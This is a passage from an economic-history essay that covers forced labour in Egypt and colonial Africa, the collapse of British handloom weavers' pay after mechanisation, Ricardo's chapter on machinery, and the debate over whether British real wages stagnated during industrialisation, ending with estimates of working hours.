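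Egypt abolished slavery in 1877 in a treaty with Britain, a year after defaulting on its foreign debts. Saleh expected the elite to replace the slaves they lost by coercing more peasants, but found no clear sign that they did. The African Economic History Network's *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion in 19th Century Egypt*, a short account of his research, concludes that abolition left state coercion largely intact, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable rise or fall.

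One possible reason is that the village headmen who dominated the Egyptian parliament had to compete with the large estates for local workers once they could no longer buy slaves. Headmen from cotton districts made longer speeches against state coercion after 1877. But the effect is statistically weak, and an uprising and a British occupation followed within five years.

Saleh also finds that wages rose more after abolition where slavery had been more common. The evidence is weak because it covers only six provinces and compares farm wages in 1873 with construction wages after 1900.

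Few of the freed people seem to have shared in any gain. The number of Sudanese in rural Egypt fell from about 149,000 in 1882 to 25,000 in 1917. Some may have gone home, and some of their descendants may have called themselves Egyptian. Saleh thinks many, most of them single men, died without children.

### Coercing people who were legally free

Employers who lost their slaves could still try to make other work harder to find. After emancipation in the British West Indies in 1838, many former slaves preferred to farm small plots, often on land they did not own. Planters pressed colonial governments to evict or imprison these squatters. Dippel and colleagues linked weaker coercion to higher wages, and also found that fewer people worked on the plantations as pay there rose. Greater demand for workers should have raised both pay and employment, so the fall in employment suggests that people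 had been taking plantation jobs because the law had closed off better options.

European governments later used similar methods in Africa. They took land from African farmers, barred some of them from growing crops for export, and imposed taxes that people had to pay in cash, which pushed them into working for settlers and foreign companies. Gardner notes that nobody knows how well the taxes worked, because so many people evaded them.

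Colonial governments also used force directly, building most African railways with coerced labour. Death rates among the workers were high, and in the French Congo whole villages emptied as people fled recruitment for one line. The railways gave some farmers more choices by making it profitable to export crops from places that had been too remote. In France's African colonies, the value of forced labour in the early years may have exceeded all the cash the government collected.

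These governments had justified conquest partly as a way to end African slavery. During the nineteenth century the number of enslaved people within Africa rose even as the overseas slave trade declined. Industrial demand was one main cause, because African rulers and merchants used slaves to produce palm oil for European factories, as well as groundnuts for soap and margarine. Gardner gives war as the other, since new states took many captives as they expanded. High transport costs kept most export farming close to the coast, so foreign demand cannot explain all of the growth in slavery.

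The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 banned forced labour for private companies, but officials kept using it for roads and described it as a traditional duty to the community. In the Second World War, Japan's conquest of South-East Asia cut off rubber supplies from the region, and demand for African rubber jumped. As in Egypt eighty years earlier, a distant war raised the price of a raw material, and many colonies expanded forced labour.

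Exports could grow without forced labour. In Uganda, which became one of Africa's leading cotton exporters, families decided how much cotton to plant. They grew a little beside their food crops and sold it for cash. In northern Côte d'Ivoire, which supplied cotton to the same industry, French officials set quotas for chiefs. The chiefs made villagers grow the crop together, sold it, paid the village's taxes and kept the rest of the money. The villagers struggled to grow enough food.

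## How mechanisation first enriched and then ruined the handloom weavers

The British weavers who turned slave-grown cotton into cloth had not been forced into the trade and were legally free to leave it. New machines made many of them prosperous for about twenty years, but by the 1830s handloom weavers were working up to sixteen hours a day and going hungry.

### Cheap yarn and the weavers' good years

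Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers cross the yarn on a loom to make cloth. In the mid-eighteenth century spinning was the bottleneck, because three adults had to spin full-time to supply one good weaver. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, repeats an account of weavers who walked three or four miles in a morning and called on five or six spinners to get enough yarn for the rest of the day.

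Three inventions removed the bottleneck. The jenny, worked by hand, let one person spin many threads at once. The water frame drew the thread out between rollers. It had to be installed in a mill, but low-skilled workers could run it. Samuel Crompton's mule combined the two designs. Acemoglu and Johnson give the hours of work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton.

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| By hand, early 1700s | over 50,000 |
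| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |

People still had to weave all this yarn by hand, and merchants competed for anyone who could do it. Villagers turned barns and cart-houses into loom shops. The number of handloom cotton weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 164,000 in 1801. Weavers of muslin, a light cotton cloth, delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts, and some came by coach. One witness later told Parliament that some weavers had earned about £100 a year in 1790, or 38 shillings a week. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a similar estimate of 40 shillings for a four-day week in the best years.

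Weavers of coarse cloth did much worse. In 1793 a diarist in Oldham wrote that weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton fabric, could hardly earn the necessities of life. Chapman thinks that buyers had moved to finer cloth, and that coarse weaving was so easy to learn that people who failed at better work fell back on it.

### What hand spinners lost

Acemoglu and Johnson treat spinning as a case where automation helped workers, because displaced spinners could take up weaving. Rioters attacked spinning machines in 1779 but not afterwards. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, say the attacks stopped because growing trade quickly gave displaced workers new work.

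Schneider disputes this in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun cotton, wool or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and many relied on spinning when farms had no work for them. In 1834, 34 per cent of the 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also compared places covered by both this survey and a traveller's reports from about 1770. Women spun in more than 40 per cent of them around 1770, but none reported any spinning in 1834.

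The survey cannot show how many women lost work because of machines rather than for other reasons, though some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Each account may be right about different people. A Lancashire family that had spun cotton could buy a loom and join the boom, but a woman who had spun wool in a southern farming village probably could not. Textile factories did not make up for her loss either, as in 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

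### How far weavers' pay fell

Inventors had been working on a power-driven loom since the 1780s, but few mills used one before 1810. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

Acemoglu and Johnson take their wage figures from a series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. In that series, handloom weavers earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Factory hands, who included spinners as well as weavers, earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. The average for the whole industry is each group's pay weighted by its number of workers.

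| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hands | 90,000 at 121 pence | 126,000 at 124 pence |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 at 240 pence | 240,000 at 99 pence |
| All cotton workers | 274,000 at 201 pence | 366,000 at 108 pence |

Average pay fell by almost half. Very little of the fall came from people moving into lower-paid factory jobs. If each group had kept its 1806 pay, the average in 1820 would still have been 199 pence.

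A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured weavers' pay in food. It worked out how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's wage would buy if spent on that food alone, then averaged the four results. Chapman gives the figures.

| Years | Weekly pay | Pounds of food |
|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 |
| 1804–11 | 20s | 238 |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 108 |
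| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 |
| 1832–34 | 5s 6d | 83 |

Potatoes dominate this measure because they were so cheap. In the first period a week's pay would have bought 826 pounds of potatoes but only 100 of flour and 55 of meat. The MP John Maxwell missed this when he presented the findings to the Commons and, according to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, said that the 1797 wage had bought 281 pounds of flour. The measure shows that falling prices partly offset the fall in pay. Between 1811–18 and 1832–34 money pay fell by 62 per cent, but the amount of food it bought fell by 37 per cent.

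Employers paid weavers by the piece, so any weekly wage is an estimate that depends on how much they wove. Weavers also had costs that did not fall as much as their pay. A family near Colne in Lancashire earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After paying for rent, loom repairs and similar costs, it had 46s 9d left for food and clothes in 1814 and 7s 9d in 1833. Chapman warns that the committee's figures describe the worst-paid part of the trade, though that part was large. In 1839 the most skilled weavers still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week.

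### Why one machine raised pay and the next lowered it

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the difference to the work each machine left for people. Spinning machines left weaving to people, and free weavers, unlike enslaved field hands, could bargain for part of the gain.

The power loom then automated weaving. At first it was hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s it could produce up to seven and a half times as much, and one boy could mind two power looms. As cloth became cheaper, people bought more of it, which required more yarn, but machines already spun the yarn. Households that paid less for cloth could spend more on other things, which might have created jobs elsewhere. But working families spent only about 8 per cent of their budget on clothing, so the saving was small.

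The power loom created some new tasks, such as repairing the looms, but far too few to replace the work it took over. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new tasks appeared on a large scale only with the railways from the 1830s, and later in design, maintenance and clerical work. Until then, other industries did little to help weavers, and the leading wage series show little or no rise in real wages across the country before the 1820s.

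### Whether the power loom came too late to be the cause

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Weavers' pay fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, yet in 1820 power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people. The 20 shillings of 1806 was already half of what weavers are said to have earned in the best years. The economic historian William Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that by 1808 cotton weavers were earning about half of what they had earned eight years before. He concludes that machinery cannot explain the distress behind a great weavers' strike in 1813, because the power loom was still at an early stage.

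Counting people understates the effect of power looms, however, because each loom did the work of several weavers. If the 14,150 power looms of 1820 were already as fast as the best of the mid-1820s, they could do the work of about 106,000 handlooms, or about 30 per cent of all cotton weaving. The true share was lower, since the looms were still improving. The same generous assumption gives only 8 per cent for 1813. Power looms could therefore have lowered pay considerably by 1820, but they can have had little effect on it before 1813.

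The number of handloom weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820, which suggests that too many people were entering the trade. If machines had simply reduced the demand for weavers, their numbers should have fallen along with their pay. The historian Duncan Bythell, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson rely, describes weaving as easy to learn, cheap to start and possible to do at home. The high pay of the 1790s drew in thousands of people, who then competed with one another.

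War made things worse by interrupting trade. A committee reporting on weavers' petitions in 1811 blamed falling sales of cotton goods (Hansard, *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*). Competition among employers pushed pay down too. A witness from Bolton told an inquiry in 1808 that new small manufacturers were selling cloth for less than it cost to make, which forced established firms to cut wages. Peace in 1815 brought weavers little relief, because British mills could now sell yarn to weavers in Germany, and soldiers and sailors came home needing jobs.

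Chapman objects that war, taxes and bad harvests hurt everyone, whereas weavers suffered far more than other workers. Coal miners' wages support his point, since a miner earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. The main cause must have been specific to weaving. Overcrowding fits that description for the early years, and the power loom for the later ones.

The historian E. H. Hunt thought that the power loom, after 1820, was what "most decisively forced down wages". On Wood's figures, though, pay fell by another 24 per cent between 1820 and 1830, much less than in the fourteen years before. There is a stronger case that the power loom prevented a recovery. Britain's imports of raw cotton grew from 152 million pounds in 1820 to 264 million in 1830. A similar boom had made weavers prosperous in the 1790s, but now factories could weave much of the additional yarn.

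In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration similarly reported that the cotton trade had for some time grown fast enough to absorb nearly everyone the power loom displaced. Then a slump reduced demand for cloth just as machines were making it easier to produce. The committee saw little hope that better trade would bring back the weavers' work. War and overcrowding in the trade probably started the fall in weavers' pay, and the power loom made it permanent.

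### Why weavers did not leave

By 1820 factory hands earned 25 per cent more than handloom weavers. Some weavers stayed at home because they valued their independence, as Landes thought, but most had little choice. Between 1806 and 1820 cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs, while 240,000 people were weaving by hand. The factories also preferred women and children. According to Chapman, nearly all the first power-loom weavers were women, and as late as 1824 the only men in the weaving sheds were usually the dressers, who prepared the yarn.

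The law let weavers leave, but other work was hard to find. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many labourers and that trade unions kept weavers out of other crafts to protect their own members' pay. Whole villages switched from cotton to linen, but some weavers could not spare the few days needed to learn the work or the 20 shillings to refit a loom. Others owed their employers so much that they could never get free of them.

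Weavers responded to lower rates by working longer, which helped each family a little but put more cloth on the market. Gillon, an MP who supported Maxwell, argued that weavers who worked very long hours when they had orders created a glut and then had nothing to do. The Select Committee on Emigration proposed spending £75,000 to move about 1,200 families to British North America, which would have helped only a small fraction of the weavers.

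The handloom cotton weavers did eventually leave the trade. There were still about 240,000 of them in 1831, but 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

English bootmakers had an easier time when machines reached their trade later in the century. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes research based on census records from 1851 to 1911 that found 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. The trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it, so few working bootmakers lost their jobs. By contrast, people kept entering handloom weaving for years after pay had begun to fall.

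### What weavers and Luddites asked for

The weavers petitioned Parliament to act. In 1811 a committee considered proposals to limit the number of workers in a trade, restrict labour-saving machines and give the weavers public money. It rejected all three, and was firmest in rejecting the public money. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, the authorities gaoled strikers because organising a strike was a crime.

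Some employers took the weavers' side because they disliked being undercut. In 1834 forty-five Bolton manufacturers petitioned Parliament for an inquiry, as did 10,000 other people in the area. The committee that followed recommended a minimum wage. Poulett Thomson, speaking for the government, replied that this would remedy none of the causes of the weavers' hardship that the committee had listed, which included machinery, war taxes and exports of yarn. He was largely right about machinery, because more expensive hand-weaving would have given employers another reason to buy power looms. But a minimum wage could have stopped employers from cutting pay to undercut one another.

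The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, also had specific demands. In the Midlands they were mostly stocking knitters, whose knitting frames had been in use for two centuries. They wanted employers to pay the customary rates, to stop making shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth and to stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire, however, objected to a machine itself, the shearing frame, which took over their work. In Lancashire crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

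After Parliament repeatedly turned the weavers down, many began to demand the vote. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform, and cavalry charged into the crowd. People soon called this the Peterloo Massacre. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* puts the toll at up to 18 dead and hundreds injured.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Four months after Peterloo, Ricardo was still telling the Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He withdrew this view in 1821 in "On Machinery", a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote there that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to them.

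Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief and must have heard a great deal about it. They admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo's chapter on machinery does not mention handloom weavers or power looms. The economist John Barton may also have influenced him. Barton wrote to Ricardo in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, but Ricardo rejected the argument at the time.

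Ricardo's main example is a capitalist who produces food and other necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of goods a year, so he can spend £2,000 on himself and still have £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine, which is worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of goods. After he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left for wages.

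| | Before the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | – | £7,500 |
| Money for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly output | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist has the same wealth and profit as before, but he can pay for less than half as much labour. Ricardo says he had wrongly assumed that whenever a country's net income (profits and rents) rose, its total output would rise too. He concluded that workers' belief that machines often harmed them did not come from "prejudice and error".

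This example does not match what happened to the weavers, because it assumes that total output falls, whereas British cotton output was growing fast. A shorter example near the end of the chapter fits them better. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he could grow a larger crop if he used the food of fifty of them to feed horses instead. He replaces those fifty men with horses, so they lose their work even though output rises.

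Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. If Britain rejected it, he argued, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He also expected workers to recover from the harm, because machines make goods cheaper, which lets capitalists save more out of the same profits and use the savings to hire people. And since inventions usually spread gradually, he thought new savings would mostly fund the machines, with little money taken from existing wages.

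Readers have drawn opposite lessons from Ricardo. Hollander (2019), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, observes that he seems to take both sides within the same chapter. The economist J. R. McCulloch discussed Ricardo's example in 1830 but maintained that machinery usually increases the demand for labour. In the same year Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, accepted the example as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower wages generally. Mokyr and his co-authors emphasise that Ricardo expected savings to restore the demand for labour in the long run.

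Ricardo wrote that these savings "must soon" make up for what workers had lost. When he published the chapter, handloom weavers' pay had been falling for about twenty years, and it went on falling for at least another ten.

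## Whether British wages stagnated during industrialisation

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but cotton weavers made up only about 3.5 per cent of British workers in 1801. Economic historians still disagree about wages in the economy as a whole, as Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge.

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, later Marx's co-author, described English industrialists "who grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named the decades from about 1790 to 1840 after him. In that period, British output per worker rose much faster than real wages. Other historians have since questioned whether wages fell behind and, if they did, whether machinery was the cause.

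### How historians build a real-wage series

Historians usually start with account books that record what builders or farm labourers earned in a day. They multiply the day wage by a number of working days to get a year's income, then divide that by the cost of a fixed basket of goods. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) uses a basket that Allen designed for a "respectable" life. The basket covers 2,500 calories a day for an adult, along with linen, candles, lamp oil, fuel and rent.

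The choice of goods in the basket used to measure the cost of living can matter as much as the wage records. In a hypothetical example, a labourer's money wage and the prices of food, fuel and rent all rise by 20 per cent, while the price of cloth halves. If he originally spent 10 per cent of his income on cloth, his cost of living rises by 13 per cent and his real wage by only 6 per cent. If he originally spent 30 per cent on cloth, his real wage rises by 21 per cent. *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) attributes the difference between the most optimistic and most pessimistic series for this period, by Gregory Clark and Charles Feinstein respectively, to their price indices.

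The number of days people worked each year is often a guess, and many long income series assume 250 for every year since the Middle Ages. If a man on 20 pence a day goes from working 250 days a year to 300, his income rises from 5,000 pence to 6,000, but a series that assumes 250 days doesn't show the rise or the 50 days of rest he gave up for it. If unemployment limits him to 200 days, he earns a fifth less than the series implies.

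Men's wage series also leave out women's and children's earnings. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that an unskilled man could not support a wife and three children at Allen's respectable standard on his pay alone until the nineteenth century. When a labourer's wife lost her income from spinning, the family became poorer even if his real wage stayed the same.

### The pessimists' figures

According to Allen, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. The gap opened mainly after 1800. From 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow. Wages began to keep up with output per worker only from about 1840.

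The 12 per cent comes from an index in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998), which estimated the earnings of men and women in manual work. Feinstein then adjusted for unemployment, the number of people each worker supported and the extra cost of living in towns. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, or at most about 0.2 per cent a year.

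If one price index is right for both wages and output, these figures imply a large shift of income away from workers. The labour share is the real wage divided by output per worker, so between 1780 and 1840 it changes by a factor of

1.12 / 1.46 = 0.77

This is a fall of about 23 per cent, which would take a labour share of 60 per cent down to 46. Allen's own estimates show a somewhat smaller fall, from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Over the same period, capital owners' share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20.

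### Profits, saving and investment

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. After 1800 the new industries were large enough to affect the whole economy, and they needed machinery, housing and roads for a growing number of town workers. Employers could not easily replace capital with labour, or labour with capital. In Allen's model, if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker.

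In the model, technical progress has the same effect as adding workers. If each worker can do the work of two, the economy has twice as much effective labour and needs much more capital to use it. Capital therefore became scarce and its owners could earn more from it, while wages stagnated.

The higher profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Landowners saved about 14 per cent of their income and capitalists about 20 per cent. As more of the national income went to capitalists, total saving rose, and investment grew from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and further gains in productivity then raised wages too.

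Allen fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model also closely reproduces the timing of the changes between those years, which he did not build in. This is good evidence that his explanation is possible, though another cause with the same timing could fit as well.

On this account, new technology did hold wages back for a few decades, and the profits it brought then paid for their recovery. Allen also argues that wages could not have risen in line with productivity, because the economy needed property owners' savings, but his own figures make this look too strong. Capitalists saved only about a fifth of their profits, so about four-fifths of any extra profit went to uses other than investment. If workers had been able to save, or if the government had taxed profits and invested the money, Britain might have paid for the same machines with a smaller sacrifice from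 workers.

### Whether wages really fell behind

Clark thinks workers gained more from industrialisation than capitalists did. He estimates that real wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. He also thinks the economy grew more slowly than most historians believe, with output per person rising by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with a standard estimate of 73 per cent. If he is right on both points, workers' pay did not lag behind economic growth, so there is no lag to attribute to machinery.

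Allen has answered both claims. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), he combined the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices into a new one, which was much closer to Feinstein's. Clark had also argued that national income around 1801 was higher than historians thought, which would make later growth in output slower. He thought people had hidden much of their property income from the new income tax, because rents on charity property implied a larger total than the tax returns did. But those were rents on new leases, which rose faster than existing rents during the wartime inflation. Three contemporaries estimated national income at between £204 million and £243 million, which fits the standard figure of £232 million.

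Allen makes a strong case against Clark's output figures. On wages, he argues that many of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that the pause weakens but does not disappear even with Clark's index.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) poses a more serious challenge because it accepts the pessimists' money wages. Allen put the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 46 per cent, but Crafts shows that Allen's own method gives 39 per cent and newer estimates of national income give 38. Crafts also points out that the wage series Allen used, adjusted with his own price index, rose by 18 per cent, not 12.

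The larger change comes from separating the consumption wage from the product wage. The consumption wage is the right measure of living standards because it compares pay with the prices of what workers buy. The product wage compares pay with the price of what a firm sells, as the firm does when it decides whether it can afford a worker. Historians therefore need the product wage to work out labour's share of income. In the invented example, suppose cloth is 10 per cent of what workers buy but 30 per cent of what the country produces. The consumption wage then rises by 6 per cent and the product wage by 21 per cent, although both are calculated from the same money wage.

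Crafts's estimates set each of the first three series at 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% |
| 1780 | 104 | 105 | 97 | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% |

Between 1780 and 1840, the consumption wage (pay adjusted for consumer prices) rose by 21 per cent, much less than output per worker. The product wage (pay adjusted for the prices of what workers produced) rose by 44 per cent, slightly more than output per worker. Labour's share of income fell only in the late eighteenth century, before most of the factories were built, and then recovered. Capital's share grew from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 per cent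 to less than 9.

If Crafts is right, workers fell behind because the goods they made became cheaper while much of what they bought did not, rather than because employers as a group kept a larger part of what workers produced. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell by 44 per cent relative to the price of imports, so foreign customers received a good part of the gain from cheap cotton cloth. British workers spent most of their money on other things, chiefly food, and the Corn Laws kept the price of grain high until 1846. Repealing them earlier would probably have raised the consumption wage even with the same machines.

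Allen had partly anticipated this objection by also calculating labour's share in current prices, which does not require a price index. He found that it fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. So he and Crafts also disagree about the size of the national income. Crafts's method has a weakness too, since it takes the labour share in 1800 from Allen's data and calculates the share for every other year from that figure.

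Allen's later work, however, is closer to Crafts's view. In 2019 he estimated incomes from social tables, in which people of the time listed each social class and its income. Crafts reports that these estimates put labour's share of income at 57 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence for slow growth in living standards is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that capitalists took a growing share of income from workers.

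### Higher incomes from longer working years

Humphries and Weisdorf used the pay of men hired for a whole year, so they didn't have to guess the number of working days. They collected 6,800 such payments made between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men lived with their employers, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of Allen's basket as the value of board and lodging.

They then divided a yearly income by the day wage of the time to find how many days a day labourer would have to work to earn as much. The number rises from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. The usual assumption of 250 days would therefore overstate the incomes of medieval workers and understate those of industrial workers.

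The table shows how much the consumption wage rose between 1780 and 1840 in four series, as Crafts reports them. The last column shows how much each series changed relative to output per worker, assuming the latter rose by 39 per cent.

| Series | Rise in real wages | Change relative to output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | −19% |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% | −15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | −3% |
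| Clark | 46.5% | +5% |

In Humphries and Weisdorf's series the lag almost disappears, but much of the improvement came from working more days a year. A labourer who earns a fifth more by working a fifth more days earns no more per day. Allen admits that his productivity figures also make no allowance for a longer working year, so some of the growth in output per worker that historians credit to technology may have come from people working more.

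The method depends on day labourers and yearly servants earning about the same over a year. Humphries and Weisdorf argue that they must have, because workers would otherwise have switched to the better-paid contract. The trend also hardly changed when they assumed that day labourers earned somewhat more. But day labourers may have earned less. A man who wanted 300 days' work and could find only 220 could not make his employer hire him for the year, and by 1871 only 16 per cent of hired farm workers were yearly servants.

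Independent estimates from court records also suggest a longer year, with people working as many as 330 days during the Industrial Revolution. But the criticism of the 250-day assumption applies less to Feinstein than to others, because he estimated earnings, not day wages. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's wage estimates to Feinstein's. Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share was less than 60 per cent in the early industrial period before it recovered to 65 per cent, which they regard as support for a "more nuanced" version of Engels' pause.

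### Population growth as the cause

Historians who accept that wages grew slowly can still doubt that machinery was the cause. The main alternative explanation is population growth. England's population rose from 5.3 million in 1660 to 7.2 million in 1780, and by the end of the Napoleonic Wars it was growing by 1.5 per cent a year.

The most recent estimates come from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, who studied England from 1250 to 1870. They begin with a simple formula for the wage:

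W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. Productivity here means how much the country can produce from given amounts of land and labour, not output per worker. Because land is fixed, each additional worker adds less to output as the population grows, and the wage falls unless A rises enough to make up for it.

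The size of α determines how much the wage falls when the population grows. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. The rise in wages afterwards implies that α was about 0.7, so 10 per cent more people would lower the wage by 6 to 7 per cent. They could then work out productivity from wages and population, which are better recorded than most other things over so long a period.

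In Bouscasse and colleagues' full model, which adds capital, productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Land also became much less important because coal-fired steam engines supplied power that had once required it. By 1860 α had fallen by almost half, so population growth held wages down less. They conclude that wages stagnated because the population grew quickly, and contrast this with the view that capitalists received most of the gains.

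But the pause they explain comes earlier than Allen's. They use Clark's wage estimates, which fall slightly between 1730 and 1800 and rise after that. Britain had few factories for most of that period, so if Clark's estimates are right, machinery cannot have caused most of the stagnation. Feinstein's estimates, if right, mean that several decades of slow growth after 1800 also need an explanation.

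The model also assumes that employers compete for workers and pay them according to their marginal product. If employers had gained the power to pay less than this, the method would attribute the lower wages to slower productivity growth, so it cannot rule out that weak bargaining power also held wages down.

Crafts and Mills reach a similar conclusion using Feinstein's wages for the years after 1770. They estimate that before 1760 the English population could grow by only 0.4 per cent a year without lowering real wages, and that afterwards it could grow by 1.5 per cent. They attribute much of the population growth to earlier marriage and fewer deaths from epidemics, especially smallpox. In their model, without these changes, real wages would have grown by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15 per cent, nearly doubling over the sixty years instead of rising by 9 per cent.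 The published version, Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the Counterfactual*, also attributes the slow growth of wages largely to these demographic changes.

Crafts and Mills treat the changes as coming from outside the economy. That is reasonable for smallpox vaccination but less so for marriage. If work in the new industries allowed couples to marry younger, some of the population growth was a result of industrialisation.

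Allen agrees that population mattered. When he removed population growth from his model, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause disappeared. But he doesn't think population growth is enough to explain the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. He believes the supply of capital had caught up by then, while Bouscasse and colleagues would put more weight on the declining importance of land. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the later rise in wages cannot show which explanation is right.

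### What would have happened without the machines

Crafts and Mills also calculated what would have happened to wages if the population had grown as it did but the economy could still absorb population growth of only 0.4 per cent a year. Real wages in 1840 would have been 12 per cent of their 1780 level. They admit that this could not have happened, since people would have married later or died in large numbers long before wages fell so far, but the calculation shows how much pressure the economy was under. When Allen held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, his model produced no economic growth.

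The models in which wages lag imply that workers gained much less from the new technology than they might have with slower population growth or more capital, not that the average worker would have been better off without it.

Britain also had less machinery than the phrase "Industrial Revolution" suggests. Crafts estimates that between 1800 and 1830 steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of British workers. Output per worker rose by just 16 per cent in the fifty years after 1770, so there was little gain to share.

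Wage trends differed greatly between regions, which national averages don't show. Crafts and Mills note that real wages grew significantly in the North of England, where most of the new industry was, and stagnated in the South. London builders' wages show no upward trend between 1570 and 1850. This regional pattern is evidence against the view that factories lowered workers' pay in general, although they did ruin the handloom weavers of Lancashire.

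But machines also affected workers in the South. Women in southern villages had lost their spinning work to cheap factory yarn, and farmers then began to use threshing machines, which separate grain from the stalk. Threshing by hand had given farm labourers much of their winter work. Many lost those earnings, and between 1830 and 1832 labourers protested in the Captain Swing riots.

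## Hours, health, child labour and discipline in the factory age

A labourer whose real wage rose by a fifth between 1780 and 1840 might also have given up his free Mondays, moved to a smokier town and sent his son out to work at nine. Wage series omit these changes, so historians have looked for them in court records, death registers, memoirs and mill rule books. They have found serious losses, but several began before the factories or happened mostly outside them.

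### Working hours

Hardly any eighteenth-century employers recorded how long people worked. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, therefore used witness statements from criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and at the assize courts of northern England. The witnesses testified under oath about what they had been doing when they saw the alleged crime.

If people saw crimes at random moments, the share of witnesses who were working would equal the share of waking time people spent at work. But crimes cluster at certain hours, so Voth gave more weight to witnesses from hours with few reports. His figures imply about 17 waking hours a day, or 6,205 a year. In 1760, 41.5 per cent of witnesses were at work, which gives a working year of about 2,576 hours.

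| | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at work | 41.5% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| Hours a year, both regions | 2,576 | 3,328 | 3,356 |
| Hours a year, London | 2,582 | 3,319 | 3,367 |
| Hours a year, North | 2,518 | 3,411 | 3,294 |
| Number of witnesses | 686 | 817 | 194 |

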